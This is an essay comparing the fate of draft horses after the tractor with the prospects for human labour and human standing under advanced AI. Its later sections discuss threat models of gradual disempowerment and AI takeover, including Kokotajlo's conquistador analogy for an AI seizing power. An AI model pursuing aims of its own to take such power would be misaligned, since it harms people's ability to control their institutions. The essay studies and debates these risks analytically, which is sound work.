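A tractor sales booklet of 1915 told farmers they would always need some horses for the light jobs. This was reasonable at the time. The first petrol tractors were huge machines modelled on steam ploughs, and they could plough and harrow but could not weed between rows of growing crops or drive the machinery they towed. Olmstead and Rhode describe how manufacturers removed these limits one at a time. The Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor that could work among growing row crops, and one of the first with a power take-off, a shaft that drives towed machinery. Rubber tyres, introduced in 1932, let tractors take over the hauling that horses still did. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed any horses.

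So horses and tractors worked side by side for decades. In 1940, 53 per cent of farms had horses or mules and no tractor, 19 per cent had both, fewer than 5 per cent had a tractor and no animals, and the rest had neither. Tractors already supplied nearly two-thirds of the power, but an observer visiting farms that year would have concluded that the horse was holding its own.

Falling prices also kept horses in work. As northern farmers and city firms sold their animals, the price of horses dropped everywhere, and by 1925 a grown horse was worth less than half what it had been in 1915, after allowing for inflation. Feed became cheaper too, partly because land that had fed horses now grew other crops. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 per cent of farms had a tractor in 1925, yet horse prices in the region had halved in five years. Some Californian tractor dealers shipped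 the horses they had taken in part exchange to the South. Earlier historians were puzzled when they calculated that horses and tractors cost about the same to use. Olmstead and Rhode see the small difference only as a sign of a working market, in which the price of a horse fell until using one made sense again. Very low pay had protected hand-loom weavers from faster power looms in much the same way.

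Breeders, who decided how many horses there would be, reacted much sooner. A breeder compares the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising a colt to working age. If a colt costs $100 to raise and a grown horse sells for $80, breeding loses money. Economists call the equivalent ratio of price to cost for factories and machines Tobin's q. Olmstead and Rhode found that a lasting fall of 10 per cent in the ratio for horses reduced the number of colts, relative to all horses and mules, by about 7 to 9 per cent. By the mid-1920s the number of registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys, used to breed mules) in six important states was typically less than a third of what it had been ten years before. By then horses made up only 15 to 30 per cent of new investment in farm power, although they still did most of the work.

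Jones's word "sudden" fits the breeders' decision well. They gave up on the horse within about ten years, while fewer than one farm in ten had a tractor. The horses they had already bred took another thirty years to disappear.

### An acre or five ton-miles

Economists who doubt that machines can make workers useless often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that each job should go to whoever gives up the least other work to do it. The principle also applies to horses. Suppose that in a day a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (one ton carried one mile is a ton-mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of haulage for each acre it ploughs, while the horse gives up only 5, so the horse should plough.

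A farmer with three acres to plough each day can sell whatever haulage is left over.

| Arrangement | Acres ploughed | Ton-miles to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor alone | 3 | 20 |
| Tractor ploughs all three acres, horse hauls | 3 | 25 |
| Horse ploughs one acre, tractor ploughs two and hauls | 3 | 30 |

By ploughing, the horse adds 10 ton-miles a day to what the tractor could do alone, twice as much as it could have hauled itself. The farmer should keep it only if

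10 × price of a ton-mile ≥ daily cost of keeping the horse

At 10 cents a ton-mile, a horse earns the farmer a dollar a day. If it costs 60 cents a day to keep, the farmer gains 40 cents. If tractors and lorries push the price of haulage down to 4 cents a ton-mile, the horse earns only 40 cents, and the farmer loses 20 cents a day by keeping it. This is so even though ploughing is still the best thing the horse can do. If feed is half the horse's upkeep and the price of feed also halves, the horse costs 45 cents a day, which is still more than it earns.

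Comparative advantage determines which job a horse should do if the farmer keeps it, but not whether that job earns enough to cover the horse's upkeep. It also doesn't determine whether a person's job pays enough to cover the rent.

Besides its feed, a horse needs a stable and somebody to feed, water and clean it every day, whether it works or not. According to government estimates that Olmstead and Rhode cite, tractors saved American farmers about 1.7 billion hours of labour in 1944 compared with the years around 1919, including 760 million hours spent looking after animals. A farm horse also ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. Horses and mules on and off farms ate the produce of 93 million acres in 1915 and 5 million in 1960, so most of the land that had fed them switched to feeding people.

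People lost work to the tractor as well. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it had eliminated the need for about 1.7 million farm workers, more than a quarter of the fall in farm employment since 1910. These workers, unlike the horses, could look for jobs in towns.

### The worker, the animal and the species

Horses failed to adapt as workers, but the animals already alive did better than the totals suggest. In 1940, about 314,000 horses and mules left American farms without being replaced or otherwise accounted for, and federally inspected plants slaughtered only 19,000 of them, or 6 per cent. That share peaked after the Second World War at less than half. The figures leave out animals that farmers shot or sold to uninspected slaughterhouses, so the true share killed was higher. But Olmstead and Rhode find that many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, partly out of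 attachment.

Reduced breeding alone can account for most of the decline. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture reported that farmers needed about 1.3 million new colts a year to maintain the stock and that breeders were producing half that number. A shortfall of 650,000 a year comes to 6.5 million over a decade, slightly more than farms lost in the 1920s. The average age of the animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. A horse foaled in 1915 could plausibly have worked into old age and died on the farm, with no foal bred to replace it. English bootmaking shrank in a similar way, as older men stayed and young men stopped entering the trade.

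The fall in demand was easier on horses than it would be on people, because breeders cut the supply to match and the remaining animals were still fed. Parents do not, at least deliberately, have fewer children because employers will need fewer workers in twenty years. If demand for human labour fell as far, most of the workers would still be there, and their wages would have to fall.

Judged as a species, the horse has done well. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) places the low point of the American horse population in the 1950s, after which Americans began to keep horses for pleasure. A survey for the American Horse Council, a lobby group, put the number at 9.2 million in 2003. The 2002 farm census counted only 3.75 million horses, mules and donkeys because it left out people who keep a horse or two at home. A later USDA report gives 3.6 million horses and ponies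 on farms in 2012, down from 4.0 million in 2007, so the recovery may have stopped. United Nations figures cited in dvm360's *U.S. has 9.5 million horses, most in world, report says* put the worldwide number at about 58 million in 2006.

Many of these animals live more comfortably than a plough horse did, but they have no more standing, since people still decide how many there will be and what happens to each one. The wild herds on federal land in the American West are a clear example. Kilby describes how the government sets a maximum size for each herd, removes the surplus and offers it for adoption. Until 2004 it kept unwanted horses for life. By 2005 holding the captured animals cost about $20 million a year, and Congress had allowed officials to sell the unwanted ones without conditions. Opponents challenged the change, but the horses' upkeep had depended on a budget that people could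 cut.

### Whether people are like horses

The economist Wassily Leontief, who had won a Nobel prize for tracing how industries supply one another, made the comparison between humans and horses famous in 1983. He wrote that the role of humans as the most important factor of production was "bound to diminish", just as the role of horses had diminished and then disappeared. Edwards (2026) points out in *‘Humans could go the way of horses’* that this better-known wording is a later paraphrase. American unemployment had passed 10 per cent in 1982, which made the warning seem timely. Unemployment then fell for most of the decade, and many economists concluded that Leontief had been wrong.

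His argument assumed that computers would replace people in mental work as engines had replaced horses in pulling, but it didn't say when. His mistaken timing is therefore weak evidence against the comparison, just as the growth of horse work in 1880 was weak evidence about the demand for horses in 1930.

Edwards reports that Goldman Sachs economists revisited the question in January 2026 and estimated that AI could automate a quarter of all working hours but would displace only 6 to 7 per cent of jobs. They based the second figure on the past relationship between productivity gains and job losses. That method is sensible for a technology that resembles earlier ones, but the replacement of draft horses suggests it could underestimate job losses from one that doesn't.

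Brynjolfsson and McAfee, both at MIT, thought Leontief had overlooked several differences between people and horses. They were optimistic mainly because people want some things only from other people, such as a coach's encouragement or a game between human players. They also listed skills that machines lacked, such as clearing a restaurant table, but forecast that advantage only for "at least the next decade", which ended in 2025. They did not rely on the usual argument that human wants are endless. Demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century, but that did not keep horses in work.

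Unlike horses, people can also own machines, vote and revolt, and these differences would matter even if nobody needed human labour. Alaska, for example, pays nearly every resident a yearly share of its oil income, which was $1,884 in 2014, and a government could do the same with income from robots. This assumes ownership becomes much broader than it is now, since the poorer half of the population in most societies owns around 5 per cent of the wealth. It also assumes owners keep what they own, and whether they would without political power is a question about humanity as a whole.

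Horton gives a different explanation for the horse's fate in *AI, Labor, and the Parable of the Horse*, arguing that horses did badly because they were extremely specialised and could only push or pull. On this account, accountants resemble horses because they have few similarly paid jobs to move to, while a delivery driver, who also sells, lifts, counts stock and makes small repairs, has dozens. This is persuasive for machines that take over one occupation at a time, but it assumes that the other jobs are still available, and a general substitute for human labour would be taking those too.

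The first part of Tabarrok's three-part argument in *What About The Horses?* (2025) is that AI and people are imperfect substitutes, whereas engines and horses were nearly perfect ones. Perfect substitutes replace each other at the same rate in every task. If AI were a perfect substitute for people, a system that could replace ten programmers could also replace ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Even university graduates and other workers are far from perfect substitutes for each other. As long as the rates differ between tasks, more AI lets people specialise and produce more each. Tabarrok concedes that pay could still fall if the things people make become cheap enough, as happened with the ploughing that horses did.

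The tractor's history casts doubt on this first difference. Around 1920 tractors were much better than horses at ploughing but useless at weeding between rows, so the two were very imperfect substitutes. Engineers spent the next twenty years closing the gaps in what tractors could do, because each gap gave farmers a reason not to buy. Tabarrok has to assume that the gaps between people and AI will last, and he acknowledges that rapid progress in robotics would be worrying for that reason.

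His second difference is that new technology and capital make people more productive, while a horse can't drive a tractor. But horses also gained from capital for a long time. A canal boat, for example, raised the load a horse could move fiftyfold. These gains stopped when manufacturers began designing implements for tractors instead of horses, and by 1939 more people made tractors than worked in the rest of the farm equipment industry. His argument therefore assumes that investors will keep building equipment that needs a human operator even when they could build equipment that doesn't.

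The third difference is that people own the AI systems and will spend the proceeds partly on what other people make. None of the money farmers saved by using tractors went to horses as wages. Tabarrok expects much of the new income to go to restaurants, health care and handmade goods. He allows that this might not happen if AI invented a product that took up most of everyone's income, such as status goods in a virtual world.

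### Where the saved money goes

Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, published in May, builds a whole argument on this last point. Every dollar that AI saves somebody gets spent on something else. For human labour to go the way of the horse, no purchase anywhere could involve human work at any stage, including design, delivery and cleaning the factory. Labour's share of income can be written as

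labour share = Σ (share of spending on an activity × share of that spending that pays for human work)

So far, people have tended to spend the savings from automation on goods and services that need more human labour. American consumers spent most of their money on goods in 1929. They now spend about two-thirds of it on services, where a larger share of income goes to wages. Industries that buy a lot of software pay 67 per cent of their value added to workers, compared with 55 per cent in those that buy the least. Albrecht also cites research that attributes more than three-quarters of the shift between sectors to rising incomes and less than a quarter to changes in prices. In experiments, buyers who learned that others could not have the same picture valued it 44 per cent more if a person had made it, but only 21 per cent more if AI had made it.

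Albrecht then tries an extreme case. Suppose that 85 per cent of spending goes to things with no human labour in them at all, and the other 15 per cent goes to things such as surgery, care of the old and live performance, with human work making up at least 30 per cent of the cost:

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

Labour would still receive 4.5 per cent of income. Albrecht calls this the lowest possible bound, but it depends on the two assumed numbers. If they were 5 per cent and 10 per cent, labour would receive only 0.5 per cent.

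The test is also too easy to pass. Draught animals still supplied 3.4 per cent of the power on American farms in 1960, but nobody thinks horses had avoided being replaced. Albrecht rightly says that a smaller share of a much larger total can be worth more. Farm power grew to about 4.6 times its 1910 level, but it would have had to grow about thirtyfold to keep as many animals in work. If labour's share fell from 60 per cent to 4.5, total income would have to rise more than thirteenfold for workers as a group to earn as much as before. That would take about 130 years at 2 per cent annual growth, or 27 years at 10 per cent.

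Albrecht was partly answering Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), which the economist Philip Trammell had published in March. Trammell begins by making the optimists' case more exactly than most of them do. He imagines that people value machine-made goods, K, and human work, L, like this:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can add at most ten units of satisfaction and human work only one, but each extra machine-made good adds less than the last. If the amount of human work (L) is fixed at 1 and prices reflect what the last unit of each is worth to buyers, labour gets 9 per cent of spending when the amount of machine-made goods (K) is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10. People with even a mild taste for human work could therefore end up spending nearly all their money on it, because everything else had become so plentiful.

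Trammell doubts that this will happen, because the formula assumes that machines will only make more of the same goods, while in practice companies invent new ones. The original Coca-Cola's share of American soft-drink sales fell from over half in 1940 to less than a fifth today. Many people still love it, but rivals kept bringing out other drinks. Similarly, an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and tents and would spend the rest of their money on singers, without foreseeing that they would buy cars and telephones.

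He adds that enjoying human work takes time. If an evening of machine-made entertainment becomes better than an evening at a concert, people will skip the concert even when it is free. People will also spend money on other scarce things instead of human work, such as beaches, or weapons and lawyers, whose value depends on having more of them than one's opponent. And some rich people would rather own more capital than buy anything.

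Albrecht takes the growth of services as a sign of what richer people want. Trammell answers that until now only people could teach, nurse or cut hair, so the record can't show whether customers wanted a person or just the service. He also cites the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer Americans do spend more of their budgets on labour-intensive things, yet labour's share of American income fell anyway as firms found new uses for capital. That is better evidence than the soft-drink example. Trammell's forecast still assumes that AI will keep inventing things people prefer to human company and skill, and he grants that chess is a counterexample, since people pay more to watch human players than the programs that beat them.

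Neither predicts that pay must collapse. Trammell thinks wages could well rise even as labour's share of income falls towards zero, though he doesn't rule out that they could fall. He is concerned about who would influence the future if nearly all income went to owners, and says a labour share below 5 per cent would hardly differ from none in that respect. In Albrecht's worst case, labour's share is 4.5 per cent.

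## Humanity as the unit under advanced AI

The owners Trammell is worried about are still people, so even if they took nearly all income, humanity would be as much in charge as before. But if AI took over the decisions that owners, officials and voters now make, as it could, people would lose their standing to machines. The species is the only unit large enough to cover that loss. Some people building AI already think in these terms. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that slowing AI down to give ourselves "more time as a species" would probably be good, if anyone could arrange it.

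### An untested species

Optimists who say that humanity has always adapted are right about long-run living standards, but standing is a separate matter. Britain's landowners lost standing to mill owners, Korea lost its independence to Japan, and the bison nations lost theirs to the United States. In each case, the standing passed to other people. The power loom gained none, because it couldn't own a mill or vote on a tariff. Humans therefore held all the standing before and after each transition, and would have done so however badly the transition had gone.

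The record therefore can't tell us how humanity would fare against a technology that could hold standing itself. Suppose that one person is 90 per cent confident that people would stay in charge of such a technology, and another is only 10 per cent confident. Both would have expected looms, railways and telephone exchanges to leave humanity in charge, because none of those machines could have taken its place. In the notation of probability,

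P(past record | humanity would keep its standing) = P(past record | humanity would lose it) = 1

Evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well favours neither, so two centuries of machinery should leave people on both sides as confident as they were. Humanity's standing as a species has not been tested, so there is no record of success in keeping it.

One objection is that humanity has already lived with nonhuman powers, such as companies and states. These can pursue aims that few of their members share, and some have done terrible harm. But they were at best a partial test of life under advanced AI, because people staffed all of them and could strike, refuse orders or stop paying taxes. Draft horses came closer to being replaced altogether, but they are also an imperfect comparison because they had no standing in society to lose.

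The lack of a test removes one reason for confidence that humanity will keep its standing, but it doesn't show that humanity will lose it. New bridges are untested too, and most stay up. Anyone who expects humanity to lose its standing still has to explain how that would happen.

### The reply that institutions do the adapting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the idea that AI is a rival to humanity. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, criticises utopian and dystopian writers alike for treating AI as "akin to a separate species". It classes AI with electricity and the internet, which changed much of society without competing with humans. Their framework suggests replying to the untested-species argument that firms, courts, professions and regulators do the adapting, and that their long record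 does carry over to AI. The Ezra Klein Show's summary of Narayanan's October 2026 appearance, *Intelligence Isn't Power*, gave his view as being that past revolutions give us "a road map".

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote published in his and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan describes how society adapts to AI in four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, individuals start using the products, and finally organisations and laws change to suit them. The last stage takes decades. Factory owners who only replaced steam power with electricity gained little. It took about forty years to work out that electric power could be delivered wherever the work was, and to reorganise buildings, training and labour law around it. Narayanan thinks the last stage has not really begun for AI, even in software engineering.

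The delay between invention and use matters because AI does good or harm only when people use it. A guide that AI as Normal Technology published in September 2025 says this gives individuals, organisations and governments many points at which to intervene. Clinical trials, contracts and regulators would delay even an AI system that improved its own design.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published in 2026, rejects the comparison with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit the comparison. In July, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" some break with the past occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. The 2025 guide concedes that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if that happens, and that if it is wrong, it will probably be entirely wrong.

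They also acknowledge weaknesses in the institutions they rely on. The guide mentions that American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they recommended resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, over restrictions on what AI companies may release. Resilience requires legislators, agencies and local bodies to work together, and they admitted that the US federal government is not known for doing this well. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called institutions an important source of stability that needs "serious reforms".

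Hartzog and Silbey (2026), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, are more pessimistic. They agree that the great strength of courts, universities and the press is their ability to adapt, but they think this ability comes from relationships between people, which AI damages. If so, the fact that these institutions adapted well to electricity would be weak evidence that they will adapt to AI, since electricity did not do the work of judges or reporters.

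Another weakness of the reply is that an institution's record of survival doesn't show that it kept serving the same people. The Japanese state adapted well by ceasing to depend on the samurai, and a company or government could adapt to AI by ceasing to depend on people. Narayanan sees this danger. He told his audience that a future in which AI systems own and run companies is "already dystopian", whether or not those systems do what their designers intended. He differs from more worried writers mainly in thinking that policy can prevent such a future.

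### Why institutions serve people

The fullest account of how institutions might stop serving people is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the hypothesis of that name. It argues that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people fed, trained and reasonably willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because it has never been absent.

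In the economy, the dependence works through wages. Household spending makes up about 70 per cent of American national income, and workers receive about 60 per cent of that income. Companies grow, ship and brew coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work instead, the money would by default go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

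States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed a skilled workforce and an army willing to fight. Even a dictator needs police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Automated police and soldiers would remove that check.

Culture has depended on human minds to spread ideas. A belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with their communities, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems also produce and spread ideas, a destructive ideology might survive without healthy human followers.

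Kulveit and colleagues argue that using government to correct the economy, for example by taxing AI profits and paying everybody an income, would move the problem without solving it, because citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on their taxes. Competition can create the problem without a plot by AI systems or anyone else. A company that insists on slow human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival governments.

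The best existing evidence comes from rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources and need little tax from their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent much of their oil money on public jobs, health care and subsidies for citizens. They are better examples of countries where people live fairly well but have little say in how they are governed.

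Norway is a counterexample. It was already a democracy when companies found oil under the North Sea in 1969, and it still is. Democracies also spend heavily on retired people, whose labour they don't need, because retired people vote and everybody else expects to grow old. So a group can keep its political rights after its work is no longer needed, at least for some decades. But neither example settles the question, because Norway still needs its workers, and pensioners live among a working majority.

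### Growing richer while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues accept that technology has usually raised human welfare overall, but argue that it did so only because growing economies needed people. Earlier machines made workers more efficient or took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, which left people free to do something else. A general substitute for people would break the link between growth and human welfare, so the past record would be a poor guide.

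"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two ways humanity could lose power to AI. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or grow richer but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is rich by the usual measures.

One can lead to the other even if human income does not fall. Suppose people need a quarter of all land to feed themselves, land goes to the highest bidders, and AI systems spend a tenth of their income on land for power stations and computers. To hold a quarter of the land, people have to pay a quarter of the total spent on it, which is a third of what the AI systems pay.

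| | Before AI | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Human income | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Human share of income | 100% | 20% | 2% |
| AI spending on land | 0 | 80 | 980 |
| What people must pay for a quarter of the land | Little | 27 | 327 |

At a total income of 1,000, people have 200 to spend, twice as much as before, and can feed themselves for 13 per cent of it. At 10,000 they still have 200, but the land they need costs 327. They could not afford enough food, even though manufactured goods and entertainment might be cheaper than ever. A government could prevent hunger by reserving land for people, but people would need to have kept control of the government.

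Living standards are therefore a poor warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a scenario, inspired by simulations by economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise during the early years of automation and then collapse before it is complete. They compare relative cultural disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better means than ever of making and sharing their art but little influence over the states around them.

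### Whether people would resist

The Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026) criticises this whole family of forecasts in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as onlookers. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. The Luddites did so, as did the Swing rioters, who broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička adds that the workers AI threatens now include skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of machinery.

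He also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform. The European Union regulates more strictly than the United States and protects workers more strongly, while the Chinese state controls both the technology and the public debate about it. He expects AI to spread at different speeds, and conflict to break out within and between countries. He describes a possible turning point, a "social singularity", when the expectation of overwhelming AI changes politics before the technology arrives. A forecast of disempowerment could then turn out wrong because it frightened people into preventing it.

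Jedlička is right that *Gradual Disempowerment* says little about conflict, but it does discuss resistance. It suggests that governments with advanced AI could predict and stop unrest, and that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics. It also lists remedies and says that people can still intervene.

His examples also support Kulveit and colleagues, because they suggest that resistance works best while the people resisting are still needed. The Luddites and the Swing rioters failed to stop the machines, and the rebel samurai lost to an army of conscripts who had made them unnecessary. The screenwriters won protections from studios that still needed their scripts. Resistance would therefore be most effective early on, when disempowerment is hardest to see. Differences between countries help only if the cautious ones can keep up, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that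 the most powerful economies might turn out to be those whose people have lost the most influence.

Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. He allows that disempowerment could proceed gradually for a long time before a revolt interrupted it, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He also warns that it would be survivorship bias to rely on our having escaped earlier technological traps. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the hypothesis from the opposite direction, questioning whether today's institutions serve people well enough to notice and correct such a problem. If they don't, Kulveit and colleagues start from too hopeful a position.

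### The case for a class

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made the best-known case for a unit smaller than humanity in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of oil-rich governments to neglect their people. Drago and Laine argue that powerful people and institutions invest in other people mainly because those people produce things they want. Once AI can produce those things more cheaply, they argue, its owners will no longer need other people and will have little reason to pay for their education, health or goodwill.

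On this account, humanity keeps all its standing, but a few people hold nearly all of it. Most people could lose their standing to those few much sooner than humanity could lose its standing to machines, because owners can stop needing workers while still making every important decision themselves. Humanity loses its standing only when AI has taken over the owners' role too.

But the owners might not keep their position. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that owning capital is not enough to hold on to power during rapid growth. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which had great wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Crafts's figures for landowners' falling share of national income fit this. If AI systems came to choose the investments and manage the companies, today's shareholders could lose power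 as those landowners did.

### The case for a nation

Governments usually judge AI policy by what it does for their own country, and competition between countries is one of the strongest pressures to give AI more authority. The nation is a sensible unit for a defence ministry, because a state that keeps people in charge of defence and administration may fall behind one that doesn't, much as Asian states without modern armies lost their independence in the nineteenth century.

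In a January report on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said panellists had cautioned against calling AI competition between the United States and China a symmetrical race. American companies tend to emphasise breakthroughs, while China puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries. The two governments compete over chips and supply chains but are beginning to agree about AI's catastrophic dangers, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026).

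A country could win a contest over advanced AI while its citizens lost their influence over the country. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can keep meaningful agency only if rival powers are stable enough to let them build the institutions for it, and that this stability in turn depends on people keeping their agency. Judging adaptation by the nation's fate alone would leave out that agency, but it would be hard to see why governments keep acting against it if we considered only the species.

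### The case for a conquered people

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2020 essay that small groups with fairly modest advantages had taken over much larger societies. His examples were Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Kokotajlo concluded that an AI system might not need overwhelming superiority to take power.

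There are good objections to these examples. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs did most of the fighting in Mexico. Smallpox weakened both empires, and the Incas had just fought a civil war. Albuquerque's victories are partial evidence against the disease explanation, because people around the Indian Ocean were used to the same illnesses as Europeans, but he seized ports rather than whole empires. The examples also suffer from survivorship bias. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico.

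The importance of local allies weakens the claim that a few hundred men could conquer an empire alone, but it also makes the precedent more relevant to AI. The Tlaxcalans judged the war by what it did to their old enemies, and by that standard they won. The Spanish crown rewarded them with privileges, but they still became its subjects. A company or government that used AI to defeat a rival could make a similar mistake, counting the rival's defeat as a victory while losing its own independence.

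The comparison with conquest applies to AI only if AI systems come to have aims of their own and the means to pursue them. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Narayanan and several colleagues published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo's side expected AI to radically change the world within a decade, possibly through superintelligence, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual growth like that brought by earlier technologies. If Kokotajlo is right, the conquered people would be all of humanity, so the people and the species would be the same unit.

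### What "human control" leaves open

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. China had used similar words that month in its account of talks between presidents Trump and Xi, which said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Both statements treat humanity as a single unit, so they would be satisfied even if a handful of company heads or party leaders controlled AI and everybody else lost their influence. Burnham's full proposal goes further and includes independent checks and public disclosure of risks.

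In one hypothetical world of 1,000 people, ten people make every important decision and AI systems make none. In another of the same size, AI systems make 40 per cent of these decisions and the 1,000 people share the rest equally. The first world scores higher on the species measure because humans control 100 per cent of decisions there and 60 per cent in the second. But 990 people in the first world have no part in decisions, so they would have reason to prefer the second, where everyone has some say.

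*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human agency from 0, for none, to 1, for strong influence. It acknowledges that this score doesn't determine how people share that influence or which decisions they can still contest. A world in which AI holds a 40 per cent share of influence may be less stable than it looks, since that share could keep growing. A concentration of power among people might be easier to reverse, because rulers die and quarrel, although rulers with automated armies would be harder to remove than earlier rulers.

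The public may want both to keep humans in charge of AI and to prevent the concentration of power. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports a poll in which 80 per cent of American voters backed a statement supporting both aims. The campaign behind the declaration published the poll. The statement also promised to protect children and privacy, so the result doesn't show which of the two aims voters would choose if they could have only one.

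### Five conditions for keeping standing

Units that kept their standing through earlier transitions usually had some leverage over decision-makers. Humanity's position can be compared with theirs on five conditions.

| Condition | A unit that lacked it | Humanity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Its labour is needed | Draft horses by the 1950s | Met |
| It owns the new technology | Hand-loom weavers | Met, though ownership is concentrated |
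| It has political voice | Indian hand spinners | Met in some countries |
| It can move or retrain | The bison nations | Met for many individuals, doubtful for the species |
| No one else controls its numbers | Draft horses | Met |

Most evidence from 2026 shows that people's work is still needed. In a May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the journalist Derek Thompson's summary that American unemployment was below 5 per cent, and that employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. In his July keynote for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan said that the number of translators had stayed roughly stable and the number of radiologists had grown, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had predicted a decade earlier that radiologists would be almost extinct within five years. He also said that writing and debugging code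 had been only about a third of a software engineer's work, and that the work of deciding what to build and taking responsibility for it had not shrunk.

These figures are reassuring about the present, but the number of American horses was also rising in 1900. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI systems, suggests another reason job totals could mislead. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Early losses would then look like some workers losing to others, as in every earlier transition, even if the human part of the winning teams was shrinking.

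People and their companies own AI systems, and campaigners want to keep it that way. In March, Dawn reported on a declaration that called for a ban on legal personhood for AI. Such a ban would make it harder for an AI system to own property. In August, the security researcher Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders argued in an essay reprinted on Schneier on Security (2026) that the United States should nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them. That would transfer ownership from shareholders to a government, which would be a large change for a class or a nation but no change for the species. Legal ownership may give people less control if AI systems choose the investments and the owners only approve them.

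Billions of people can vote, but their votes matter only if elected governments still make the decisions. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a future in which elections continue while AI systems make the real choices in ways nobody can follow. In the paper's simulations, people lose the capacity to recover control in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years if governments adopt standard safeguards. These figures depend on the assumptions of a speculative model, so they are not evidence of how long it would take.

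Real examples are still modest. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, a collection of warning signs by a co-author of the original paper, reports that Albania has appointed an AI system called Diella as a government minister. Diella began as a chatbot that helped citizens use online services, and the title alone doesn't show that it has much power. People routinely delegate decisions to lawyers, civil servants and software, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that they keep their influence if they can still change the goals and rules and take the authority back. A better test is whether Albanians could reverse Diella's decisions, and whether enough officials would still know how to do the work.

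Narayanan expects people's work to move from building things to judging them, as sailors moved from rowing ships to steering them. He says he spends about ten hours a week learning new methods and subjects. Many workers have less time for this than a professor does, but his advice to retrain is sound as long as there is something people do better than AI, or something people want only from other people.

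This condition is harder for the species to meet. Displaced telephone operators could look for office work, and Swedish ironworkers could move to another region. If AI becomes a general substitute for human labor, humanity has no second economy to move to, and a new skill helps only until AI acquires it. AI could then leave everyone with as few choices as the bison nations had, even without government restrictions.

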